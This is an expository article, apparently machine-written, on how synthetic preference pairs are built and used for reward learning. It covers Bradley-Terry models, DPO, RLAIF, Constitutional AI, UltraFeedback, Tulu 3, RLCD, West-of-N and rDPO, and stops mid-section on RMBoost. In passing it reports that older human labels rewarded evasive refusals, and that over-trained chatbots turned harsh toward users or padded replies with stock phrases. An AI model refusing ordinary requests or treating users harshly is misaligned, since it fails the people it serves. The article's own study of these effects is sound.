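# Synthetic preference pairs for reward learning: teacher models, simulated users and the loss of diversity

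## Preference pairs, reward models and the shortage of human labels

A preference pair is a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge has marked as better. Developers of language models collect many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train another model, the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, where each pair consists of two stretches of behaviour rather than two texts.

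Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, so much of the feedback used in reward learning now comes from other models or from programs that imitate human choices. These synthetic pairs cost very little, but it is less clear how closely a reward learned from them matches what people want, or whose preferences it reflects.

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. In February 2025, two commercial chatbots answered the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". Response A is two neat rhyming stanzas about a fish who finds new joys every day. Response B rhymes loosely and plays on the fish's supposed three-second memory, which makes each lap of the bowl feel new. An annotator who picks A produces one preference pair. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and choosing between them is much easier than writing a better one, which is Lambert's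 reason for collecting comparisons.

### From pairs to a reward

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function (sigmoid) of the difference in score:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

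If A and B have equal scores, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the chance of choosing A is 1/1.33, or about 75%. A gap of 3 gives about 95%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

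The reward model usually starts life as a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each pair, the training loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where x is the prompt. Suppose the model currently scores the rhyming goldfish 1.1 above the other one. If the annotator chose the rhyming poem, the loss is −log 0.75, about 0.29. If the annotator chose the other, it is −log 0.25, about 1.39. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by pushing chosen responses up and rejected ones down, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong.

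Annotators can also rank more than two responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and every pair in a ranking was used, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that human preferences are consistent enough to fit on a single scale. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time, the gaps in score add up to 2.2 and the model predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. Real choices may not fit this prediction. Lambert notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number.

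### From the reward to a policy

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning. They do not simply maximise the score. The usual objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

over responses y that the policy itself writes. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to a response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the price of moving away from that starting model. Averaged over responses, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

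Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this drift penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training pairs, so a policy that moves far from such text will find poor responses that score highly. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The same paper showed how to do without a separate reward model. For any reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for r gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is very hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization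 (DPO):

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

In DPO, the policy trains directly on the pairs, as in an ordinary classification problem, without generating new responses. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. But in their work on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a large human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept a separate reward model because that approach had done better in an earlier comparison on similar data. DPO doesn't protect against bad labels either. It still fits an implicit reward to the pairs, so faults in them affect the policy just as they would with a separate reward model.

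### Why human labels are scarce

Published prices for preference data vary widely. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent. He says in a lecture that a typical contract with a data vendor runs to about $500,000, and that buyers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for.

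*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. This is probably near the bottom of the range, because the annotators could use search engines and language models, and some of the paper's authors labelled without pay.

Time limits human labelling as much as money does. The Skywork annotators, fewer than twenty of them, took ten seconds to five minutes per pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, a million labels would take more than six years. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes slower and more careful work, in which a professional annotator completes about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's vendors used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions to label 40,476 pairs, with three to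 five people judging each.

Labels also become outdated. According to a Manning textbook chapter on preference data, developers need judgements on responses from the model they are currently training, and that model keeps changing. Ouyang and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which annotators compare responses from the latest policy and developers use the comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new policy.

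Paid human preference labels are noisy. The InstructGPT annotators, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Random guessing between two options would give 50%.

Recent figures look similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels. That seems too low, because the final labels are majority votes, and a model could in principle predict a majority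 better than one expert predicts another.

Some of the disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by ten points in either direction, but the results suggest that many labels on close pairs are nearly random.

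Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one annotator had called a tie and another had picked a winner. When two annotators each picked a winner, they usually picked the same one.

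Wang and colleagues report a much higher weighted kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. It therefore describes the cleaned dataset and is weak evidence of how often the annotators agreed before this filtering.

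### Tasks without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train models without preference data. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. Simple formatting instructions, such as answering in lowercase, are just as easy to check.

No such check exists for whether a story is engaging. Wang and colleagues mention creativity, pace and plot as qualities that are hard to verify, and Lambert adds the clarity of an explanation and the kindness of its tone. The quality of a long research report is also hard to verify, even though many of its facts can be checked. Lv and colleagues scored reports against a general rubric, a fixed list of weighted criteria that people wrote in advance. The report with the higher score was the one experts preferred in 48.8% of cases, no better than chance.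 Rubrics written for each question did better. The best came from a model trained partly on the experts' choices and reached 65.7%.

Even for code, automatic tests can check only part of what makes a response good. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference judged comments and coding style along with correctness. A reward model trained only on their code labels did poorly on benchmarks where correctness alone decides the winner, scoring 54.8% on the coding part of one benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that such labels complement automatic tests, since working programmers care about style and comments as well as correctness.

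### Which parts of a pair can be synthetic

A preference pair has three parts (the prompt, the responses and the label), and a model can supply any of them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots, 17 language models wrote the responses, and people supplied the labels. Lv and colleagues had a language model compose research questions from a web of linked facts, and GPT-5 reworded them to sound more natural. Models also wrote the reports that served as responses, so only the labels, which experts supplied, came from people.

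Models write the responses in almost every dataset of this kind, because the purpose is to improve what models write. The choice between human and synthetic data therefore matters most for the label, which is a judgement of which response is better. This judgement can come from a person (a human label) or a machine (a synthetic label). Either can be a plain choice or a probability such as 0.65, called a soft label.

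Three kinds of machine judge are common in the research. A teacher model writes the responses in a pair, labels them, or does both. The model trained on those pairs is the student. A teacher model can replace human annotators entirely, which is called AI feedback. A scripted teacher is a program that has access to the true reward and uses it to label pairs, often with deliberate errors. In a simulated walking task, for instance, it might pick whichever of two clips covers more distance, but reverse one label in ten. A simulated user is a language model instructed to judge or converse as a particular person, whose description is called a persona, such as a retired nurse who dislikes long answers.

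Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out as the data grow, but a teacher's bias remains, meaning a systematic difference between its labels and those of the people it stands in for.

### Reward diversity

Everything so far has assumed that all annotators share one reward. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods make this assumption and treat disagreement between annotators as noise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this reduces disagreement to the majority's choice, and they propose learning a distribution over several reward functions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that go further and give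 each user a separate reward function. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, it had already conceded in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the average annotator may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

Reward diversity is the range of different people's reward functions that we can still distinguish using the data. Suppose that 100 readers judge the two goldfish poems and 60 choose the rhyming one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of about 0.4. It would fit the same gap whether all 100 readers leaned slightly towards rhyme, each choosing it six times in ten, or 60 readers always chose rhyme and 40 never did. The pooled count for this pair cannot distinguish the two populations. Several judgements from each reader could, because in the second population the same 40 people would keep choosing the unrhymed poem. *Personalized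 Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies the general problem of when differences between users make it possible to identify, from preference data, the parts of the reward that determine what each user should get.

Papers use "diversity" for several other properties of preference data, which are easy to confuse with this one:

- Variety in prompts: the dataset asks for a goldfish poem, a tax explanation and a bug fix.
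- Variety in candidate responses, the responses to one prompt from which a pair is drawn: the goldfish prompt gets a sonnet, a haiku and a joke, and not three similar rhymes.
- Disagreement in labels: three of five annotators choose poem A and two choose poem B.
- Reward diversity: the data show that the two who chose B prefer unrhymed verse in poem after poem.

Labels can disagree without any reward diversity, because people also contradict themselves from one day to the next. A dataset with a million different prompts and varied responses to each can still have no reward diversity if a single teacher model with a single set of instructions labelled every pair.

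## How a teacher model labels a pair of responses

A teacher model labels a pair by answering a written question about which response is better. The developer writes the question once, fills in each pair, and reads the verdict from the model's output. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in detail. They had Google's PaLM 2 models judge chatbot replies and summaries of Reddit posts, then compared the verdicts with human labels. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the usual name for RLHF with a model in place of the human annotators.

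### One label, step by step

The prompt opens with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. The original text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, come next. The prompt ends with a line such as "Preferred Response=", so that the model writes its choice next.

The instructions can be short or long. In the short version, Lee and colleagues asked the teacher only which summary was better. In the long version, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as guidelines for human annotators do. The long version raised the teacher's agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%, but made little difference on chatbot replies.

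The developer can also ask the teacher to reason before it chooses, which takes two calls. In the first, the teacher explains which response is better and why. In the second, the developer repeats the prompt with that explanation added and asks for the number. With the long instructions, reasoning brought agreement on summaries to 78.0%, the best result in the study. The reasoning can be wrong. In one published example, the teacher rejected a summary for saying that a girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary said that she had not.

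The next step is to read the verdict as a probability. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the two responses are lettered A and B, and the teacher gives 0.40 to "A" and 0.10 to "B". Dividing A's probability by the total for both letters gives 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. This is a soft label for A, whereas a hard label would record only that the teacher preferred A.

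The order of the responses affects the answer, so the developer asks again with B shown first. Suppose the teacher now gives A only 0.50. The final soft label is the average of the two answers, (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.65. Only the order changed, so much of the apparent confidence in the first answer came from A's position.

Averaging is a good but inexact correction here. If being shown first adds a fixed amount to a response's log-odds, the developer should average the log-odds instead, which gives 0.67. Either way, each label takes twice as many calls. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%.

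The reward model then trains on the soft label directly. Write p for the label and d for the difference in score, r(A) − r(B). The loss for the pair is

loss = −p · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−d)

For p = 0.65, the loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) is also 0.65, which happens at a gap d of about 0.62. With a hard label for A, the loss on this pair would keep falling as the gap grew. A soft label therefore specifies how far apart the two scores should be as well as which should be higher.

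A soft label of 0.65 is the teacher model's probability of preferring A, not the share of people who would choose A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the AI's probability. The quality of the learned reward then depends on how close the two probabilities are and how the remaining difference affects training.

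### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful replies without using any human labels of harm. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies to hostile prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies.

To produce preference pairs in the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each hostile prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, one written principle, and the replies as options (A) and (B). The probabilities it assigned to each option became the soft label.

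The "constitution" for this stage was a set of 16 principles, and the researchers drew one at random for each pair. One principle was to choose the less harmful reply, favouring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers judged qualitatively that varying the principle made the reward model noticeably more robust than using the same one throughout.

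Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. This advantage disappeared when the model reasoned before its verdict, because once it had written an argument for (A), it gave (A) a probability close to 100%. The researchers therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, so that 97% became 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reduces the target score gap from about 3.5 to 0.4. The limit prevented extreme replies, but it also erased the difference between verdicts of 70% and 97%.

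The final reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers then talked to a chatbot trained with this reward model and to one trained with human labels for both qualities, and compared their replies. They judged the first chatbot less harmful and nearly as helpful.

The comparison of AI and human labels was uneven. The annotators who supplied the older human labels had often rewarded evasive replies, such as "I can't answer that", but for the final test the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained their objections. The chatbot trained on human labels was therefore judged by a standard its annotators had never been given. The result is better evidence that developers can change a standard quickly by rewriting a few principles, without collecting new human labels.

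Training for too long also made some chatbots respond harshly to users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took existing datasets of human preferences and relabeled the pairs with the largest PaLM 2 model. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 policy. People judged the policies' outputs.

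| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred the output of the policy trained on AI labels to that of the policy trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, neither clearly different from an even split. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which probably helped them win against it. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates against the starting model on summaries fell to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels.

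The reward models were less evenly matched. On human choices held back from training, the model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time for summaries and 76.0% for helpful replies, compared with 74.2% and 67.8% for the model trained on AI labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that this accuracy is an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. In another of their experiments, people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time.

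Lee and colleagues' comparison of the teacher with people on summaries also probably favours the teacher. The teacher agreed with people on 78% of pairs, against an estimated 73–77% agreement between people, but they measured the teacher only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier. The experiments as a whole involved small policies and short texts. They are good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for tasks like these, but weaker evidence about longer or more specialised work.

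AI labelling was already much cheaper than human labelling. Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $0.06 per pair, including a second call with the two responses in swapped order, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

### Skipping the reward model

The same paper tested a version without preference pairs, called direct RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the teacher rates each new response from 1 to 10. As with pairs, the researchers read the probability the teacher gave each rating, then used these probabilities to take a weighted average. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. This score is rescaled to between −1 and 1 and used as the reward.

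One motive for this design is that a reward model, like human labels, goes out of date as the policy changes. A teacher that rates each new response needs no retraining, but the developer has to run it throughout reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLAIF runs the teacher only once for each pair.

People preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Both versions used the same small teacher, so the result suggests that some of the teacher's judgement is lost when a reward model learns to imitate it.

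### From token probabilities to written verdicts

Lambert writes that developers used to read the teacher's verdict by comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B", but since these early studies they more commonly have the teacher explain its reasoning and then state a choice.

This makes soft labels harder to obtain because, as Bai and colleagues found, the probabilities are nearly always extreme after an argument for one side. One remedy is to sample several explanations and average the verdicts. If three of five explanations end in A, the label is about 0.60. Evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. Bai and colleagues saw a small gain on a set of test questions when they averaged five samples. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 and saw agreement with people fall from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop when sampling was most random. They suspect that random sampling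 produces worse explanations.

### Scoring several responses and then pairing them

A teacher can also score several responses to the same prompt, and the developer then forms pairs from the scores. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a widely used dataset this way. They collected 63,967 prompts and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that a family's writing style would not reliably indicate how good an answer was.

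GPT-4 read four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received a written description of what each rating meant and gave a reason for every rating. These ratings produced 340,025 preference pairs.

A reward model trained only on these ratings predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 66.8% across four human-labelled datasets. Adding human-labelled data to its training raised the average to 71.0%, but most of the gain came on datasets whose training portions had been added. On the one dataset that neither model had trained on, the human data made almost no difference (65.1% and 65.2%).

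*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a larger version of the same process, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used for its open language models. For most prompts, four models each wrote a response, and GPT-4o rated each response on the same four aspects. The researchers averaged the ratings, used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower.

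Suppose four goldfish poems have average ratings of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5. The first is the chosen response, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. The gap in ratings between the two could be as small as 0.5 or as large as 2.0, but the hard label is the same either way.

The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 271,409 such pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that the GPT-4o labelling cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents per pair. They use this recipe as the baseline for an approach with much weaker teachers.

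Scoring takes fewer calls than direct choice when there are many responses. Four responses make six possible pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 12 calls. Ten responses make 45 pairs and take 90 calls. Scores also rule out circular preferences, since a response with a 4 always beats one with a 3. But a five-point scale is coarse, so two responses that both average 4.0 give no label, even if the teacher would have picked one of them when asked to choose. Swapping the order is also less practical, because four responses in one prompt can appear in 24 orders.

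Making every possible pair from the scored responses adds little. *Tulu 3* reports that expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts left average performance about the same. Adding pairs with new prompts helped.

Better teachers and better responses don't guarantee better data either. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's next generation of models, the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 and updated the models that wrote the responses. The new data were no better than the old, and on some measures worse. They suspect that nearly all the responses had become good, which left little contrast within a pair. The recipe improved after they included responses from weaker models in every set and used the worst response as the rejected one instead of a random lower-scoring one.

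### Several teachers, or the model itself

A developer can ask a panel of teachers and average their labels. If three teachers give A 0.65, 0.80 and 0.35, the panel's label is 0.60. Averaging helps to the extent that the teachers make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and independent, averaging three teachers cuts the variance of the error by two thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it cuts the variance by only about a quarter. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all three share, such as a bias toward long answers.

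Evidence from *Tulu 3* suggests that strong teachers are often interchangeable, at least on benchmarks. The researchers had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. GPT-4o's labels produced the highest score, but its lead over the open model Llama 3.1 405B was 0.1 points, far too small to mean much. The researchers chose GPT-4o partly for price and convenience. Similar scores do not prove that the teachers agreed on individual pairs, so it is unclear how much a panel of teachers would add.

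In the opposite approach, called self-rewarding training, a model labels its own outputs. It writes several responses, judges them and trains on the result, and the improved model can then repeat the process. This can work because judging is often easier than writing, as with the goldfish poems. In an early example from Lee and colleagues, a direct RLAIF experiment on helpful replies used the same model as teacher and starting policy, and people still preferred the trained policy's replies 66% of the time.

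When a model learns from its own verdicts, its mistakes as a judge can shape the next version of the judge. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tracks this risk in software agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Each agent compared pairs of its own attempts that had passed all the tests, so the verdict depended on how well the agent had worked in each attempt. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked 200 of these verdicts against those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 on macro F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and weighs each possible verdict equally. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat, while the agents' performance on programming tasks kept improving. This comparison cannot show whether programmers would have agreed with either model.

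### Rubrics as rewards

Much recent AI feedback is used directly in reinforcement learning, without preference pairs. Lambert traces the growth of rubric-based rewards to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend training on tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. A model usually writes a separate rubric for each prompt. In one of his examples, a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of the rubric's ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, and others are looser principles, such as using engaging language.

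*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The judge checks one response against one criterion at a time, and the reward combines these decisions using each criterion's weight. Comparing the totals of two responses still produces a preference pair, but the developer can also see which criteria account for the difference.

The weights in a rubric can decide which response wins. Suppose a rubric for the goldfish poem gives 5 points for optimism, 3 for originality and 2 for rhyme. An optimistic poem that rhymes gets 7, and an optimistic poem that is original gets 8. If rhyme is worth 4 points instead, the rhyming poem wins by 9 to 8. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether rhyme or originality matters more, which readers disagree about.

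### What developers use now

Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes AI feedback at two stages. For preference training, the chat version of the model used pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, along with pairs made by having a strong and a weak model answer the same prompt. For reinforcement learning on general chat, an open model, Qwen3 32B, gave each response a score between 0 and 1, using a reference answer for some prompts and the response alone for others. Chat made up about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts for the reasoning version and almost 30% for the chat version. Most of the rest were mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks that a program could check.

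Other developers reuse such data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on a preference dataset from Olmo 3, so Ai2's choices about its teachers also affect another developer's model.

Lambert says that NVIDIA combines human preference data with feedback from language models in its Nemotron series, and that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for Claude. But he describes industry practice as more opaque than the academic literature, and says that leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. His account does not include what proportion of human to AI labels these companies use, what exact instructions they give their teacher models, or how they resolve conflicts between human and AI labels. The 16 principles in the 2022 paper therefore document one early experiment and may differ greatly from what Anthropic uses today.

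This problem remains even when the training recipe is public if the teacher is a closed model. Anyone can inspect the prompts and ratings behind Tülu 3, but the ratings came from GPT-4o, and outsiders cannot examine the human and synthetic preferences that shaped GPT-4o's judgements.

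## How pairs are built with the better response known in advance

A teacher model is least reliable when two responses are about equally good, which often happens when one model answers the same prompt twice. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wanted help spreading a damaging claim about someone, and both replies helped. The teacher still gave one of them a 57.7% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than about 60% of its labels.

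A developer can avoid having to judge which response is better by controlling how the responses are written. For example, the developer can ask a model for one original poem about a goldfish and one trite one, then label the first as better without consulting a judge. The label is only as reliable as the assumption that the model followed both instructions.

### Contrasting prompts

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), a method from Yang and colleagues, turns each prompt into a positive version, which encourages some quality, and a negative version, which discourages it. One model answers both, and the answer to the positive version always becomes the preferred response.

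The two prompts differ by only a few words. For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues added a short description in parentheses, such as "harmless" or "harmful", just before the assistant's reply. They wrote 16 pairs of these descriptions and drew one at random each time. The wording has to be similar because any other difference between the prompts could also show up in the responses. If the positive prompt were long and formal and the negative one short and casual, the preferred responses might be more formal as well as less harmful, and the reward model would learn to reward both.

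The order is wrong whenever the model fails to follow the instructions. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) attributes this to models' imperfect understanding of instructions and the randomness of sampling. Its method therefore also has the model score the quality of each response using contrasting prompts. A model with strong safety training would probably also refuse many of the negative prompts, leaving two harmless replies and an arbitrary label.

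Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on Meta's early LLaMA models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, and people compared its outputs with those of a policy trained on a teacher's labels. When the 7B model also produced the preference data, people clearly favoured RLCD, with average helpfulness scores of 5.9 to 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 8. When a 30B model produced the data, the scores were almost equal (4.51 to 4.49).

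To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers also kept the RLCD responses but had the model judge which was better, ignoring the prompts that had produced them. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels 86% of the time for both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the 30B model, this fell to 55% for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness and 36% for story outlines. Labelling by construction therefore helped most when the model could follow an instruction but could not yet judge the result. Today's teacher models are far better judges than either LLaMA model, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

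### Best and worst of many samples

A developer can also sample responses from the policy without special instructions and keep only the best and the worst. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) call this *West-of-N*, a contraction of "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". They first train a preference model on existing labels. The policy then writes N responses (usually 64) to a new prompt, and the preference model picks the best and the worst through a knockout tournament. These two form a synthetic pair. They then train a new reward model on an equal mixture of original and synthetic pairs.

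This method still depends on a judge, but the judge only has to be right about the extremes. Pace and colleagues prove a guarantee for this. Suppose that the base model's probability for any pair is never more than ε away from the true probability. As N grows without limit, the selected pair is then in the right order with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. The argument takes three steps:

1. Take a pair that the policy could write and whose true probability is 1. The base model must give it at least 1 − ε.
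2. The selected pair has the highest probability under the base model, so it also gets at least 1 − ε.
3. The true probability of the selected pair can be lower than this by at most another ε.

If ε is 0.1, the order is right at least 80% of the time.

Both assumptions can fail. The first step needs a pair whose order is beyond doubt, but a strong policy may write 64 good responses to an easy prompt, with none clearly better than another. If the clearest pair has a true probability of only 0.7, the same argument with an ε of 0.1 guarantees a probability of only 0.5, which is chance. The bound ε also has to hold for every pair, even unusual ones. Choosing the top response out of 64 favours responses that the base model overrates, so the model's worst errors matter more than its average accuracy. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no sign of it with up to 64 samples.

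Their results on summaries of Reddit posts show how much the extremes matter:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human choices | Best-of-64 summary preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best sample against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best sample against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

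The last column uses a separate model, trained on held-out human labels, as the judge. Synthetic pairs of two random samples made the reward model slightly worse, because the base model had to label close pairs too. The base model's own accuracy was also 72.5%, so the new reward model only matched its teacher on this measure. The base model had the easier task, since it compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one alone.

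West-of-N pairs improved the reward model about as much as the same number of extra human labels, and sometimes more. Pace and colleagues attribute this to the West-of-N summaries coming from the policy itself, while the human-labelled summaries were mostly unlike anything it would write. They also criticise RLCD because its special prompts produce responses that the policy would rarely write during training.

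### Revision after self-critique

A revised draft is usually better than the first one, and *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024) uses this to build pairs. A teacher model, Mixtral, answers a prompt, criticises its answer according to a principle such as safety, and rewrites it. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one. Constitutional AI's first stage used the same steps but trained only on the revisions.

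Here the order of each pair depends on the teacher's ability to fix its own mistakes. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, about 18% of the revisions still failed a safety check. Gallego therefore had a second model score both responses and used the scores to correct the label. If s_r is the revision's score and s_o the original's, the soft label is either s_r/(s_r + s_o), or 1 when s_r is higher and 0 otherwise. The student trains with a soft-label version of DPO, which Gallego calls refined DPO (rDPO).

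As written, neither formula handles a failed revision well. The safety scores were 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. If both responses are unsafe, the first formula divides zero by zero, and the second gives a label of 0, which trains the student to prefer the unsafe original. Discarding such pairs would be safer.

Even so, rDPO did better than ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The share of safe answers rose from 94% to 98% for one student and from 86% to 96% for another. GPT-3.5 both corrected the training labels and graded the final answers, which favours rDPO. A test on role-playing prompts is more convincing because GPT-4, which had no part in the labelling, also graded the results. The improvement there was smaller, from 4.70 to 4.82 out of 5.

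### Making a response better or worse on purpose

Editing can make a response better or worse. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) first have a model write one response. They then decide whether the second should be better or worse, and give the model this decision, the first response and a list of quality aspects, such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The model picks a few aspects and writes a second response that is better or worse on those. For example, it might turn an accurate summary into one that leaves out a key event and gets a name wrong.

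Shen and colleagues present this as a trade between two kinds of error. A teacher that judges ordinary responses makes labelling mistakes. An edited response has a more reliable label, but it may be unlike anything a model would normally write. They measure this second problem by comparing how probable the second response is with and without the editing instruction:

β = P(second response | prompt, first response, instruction) / P(second response | prompt)

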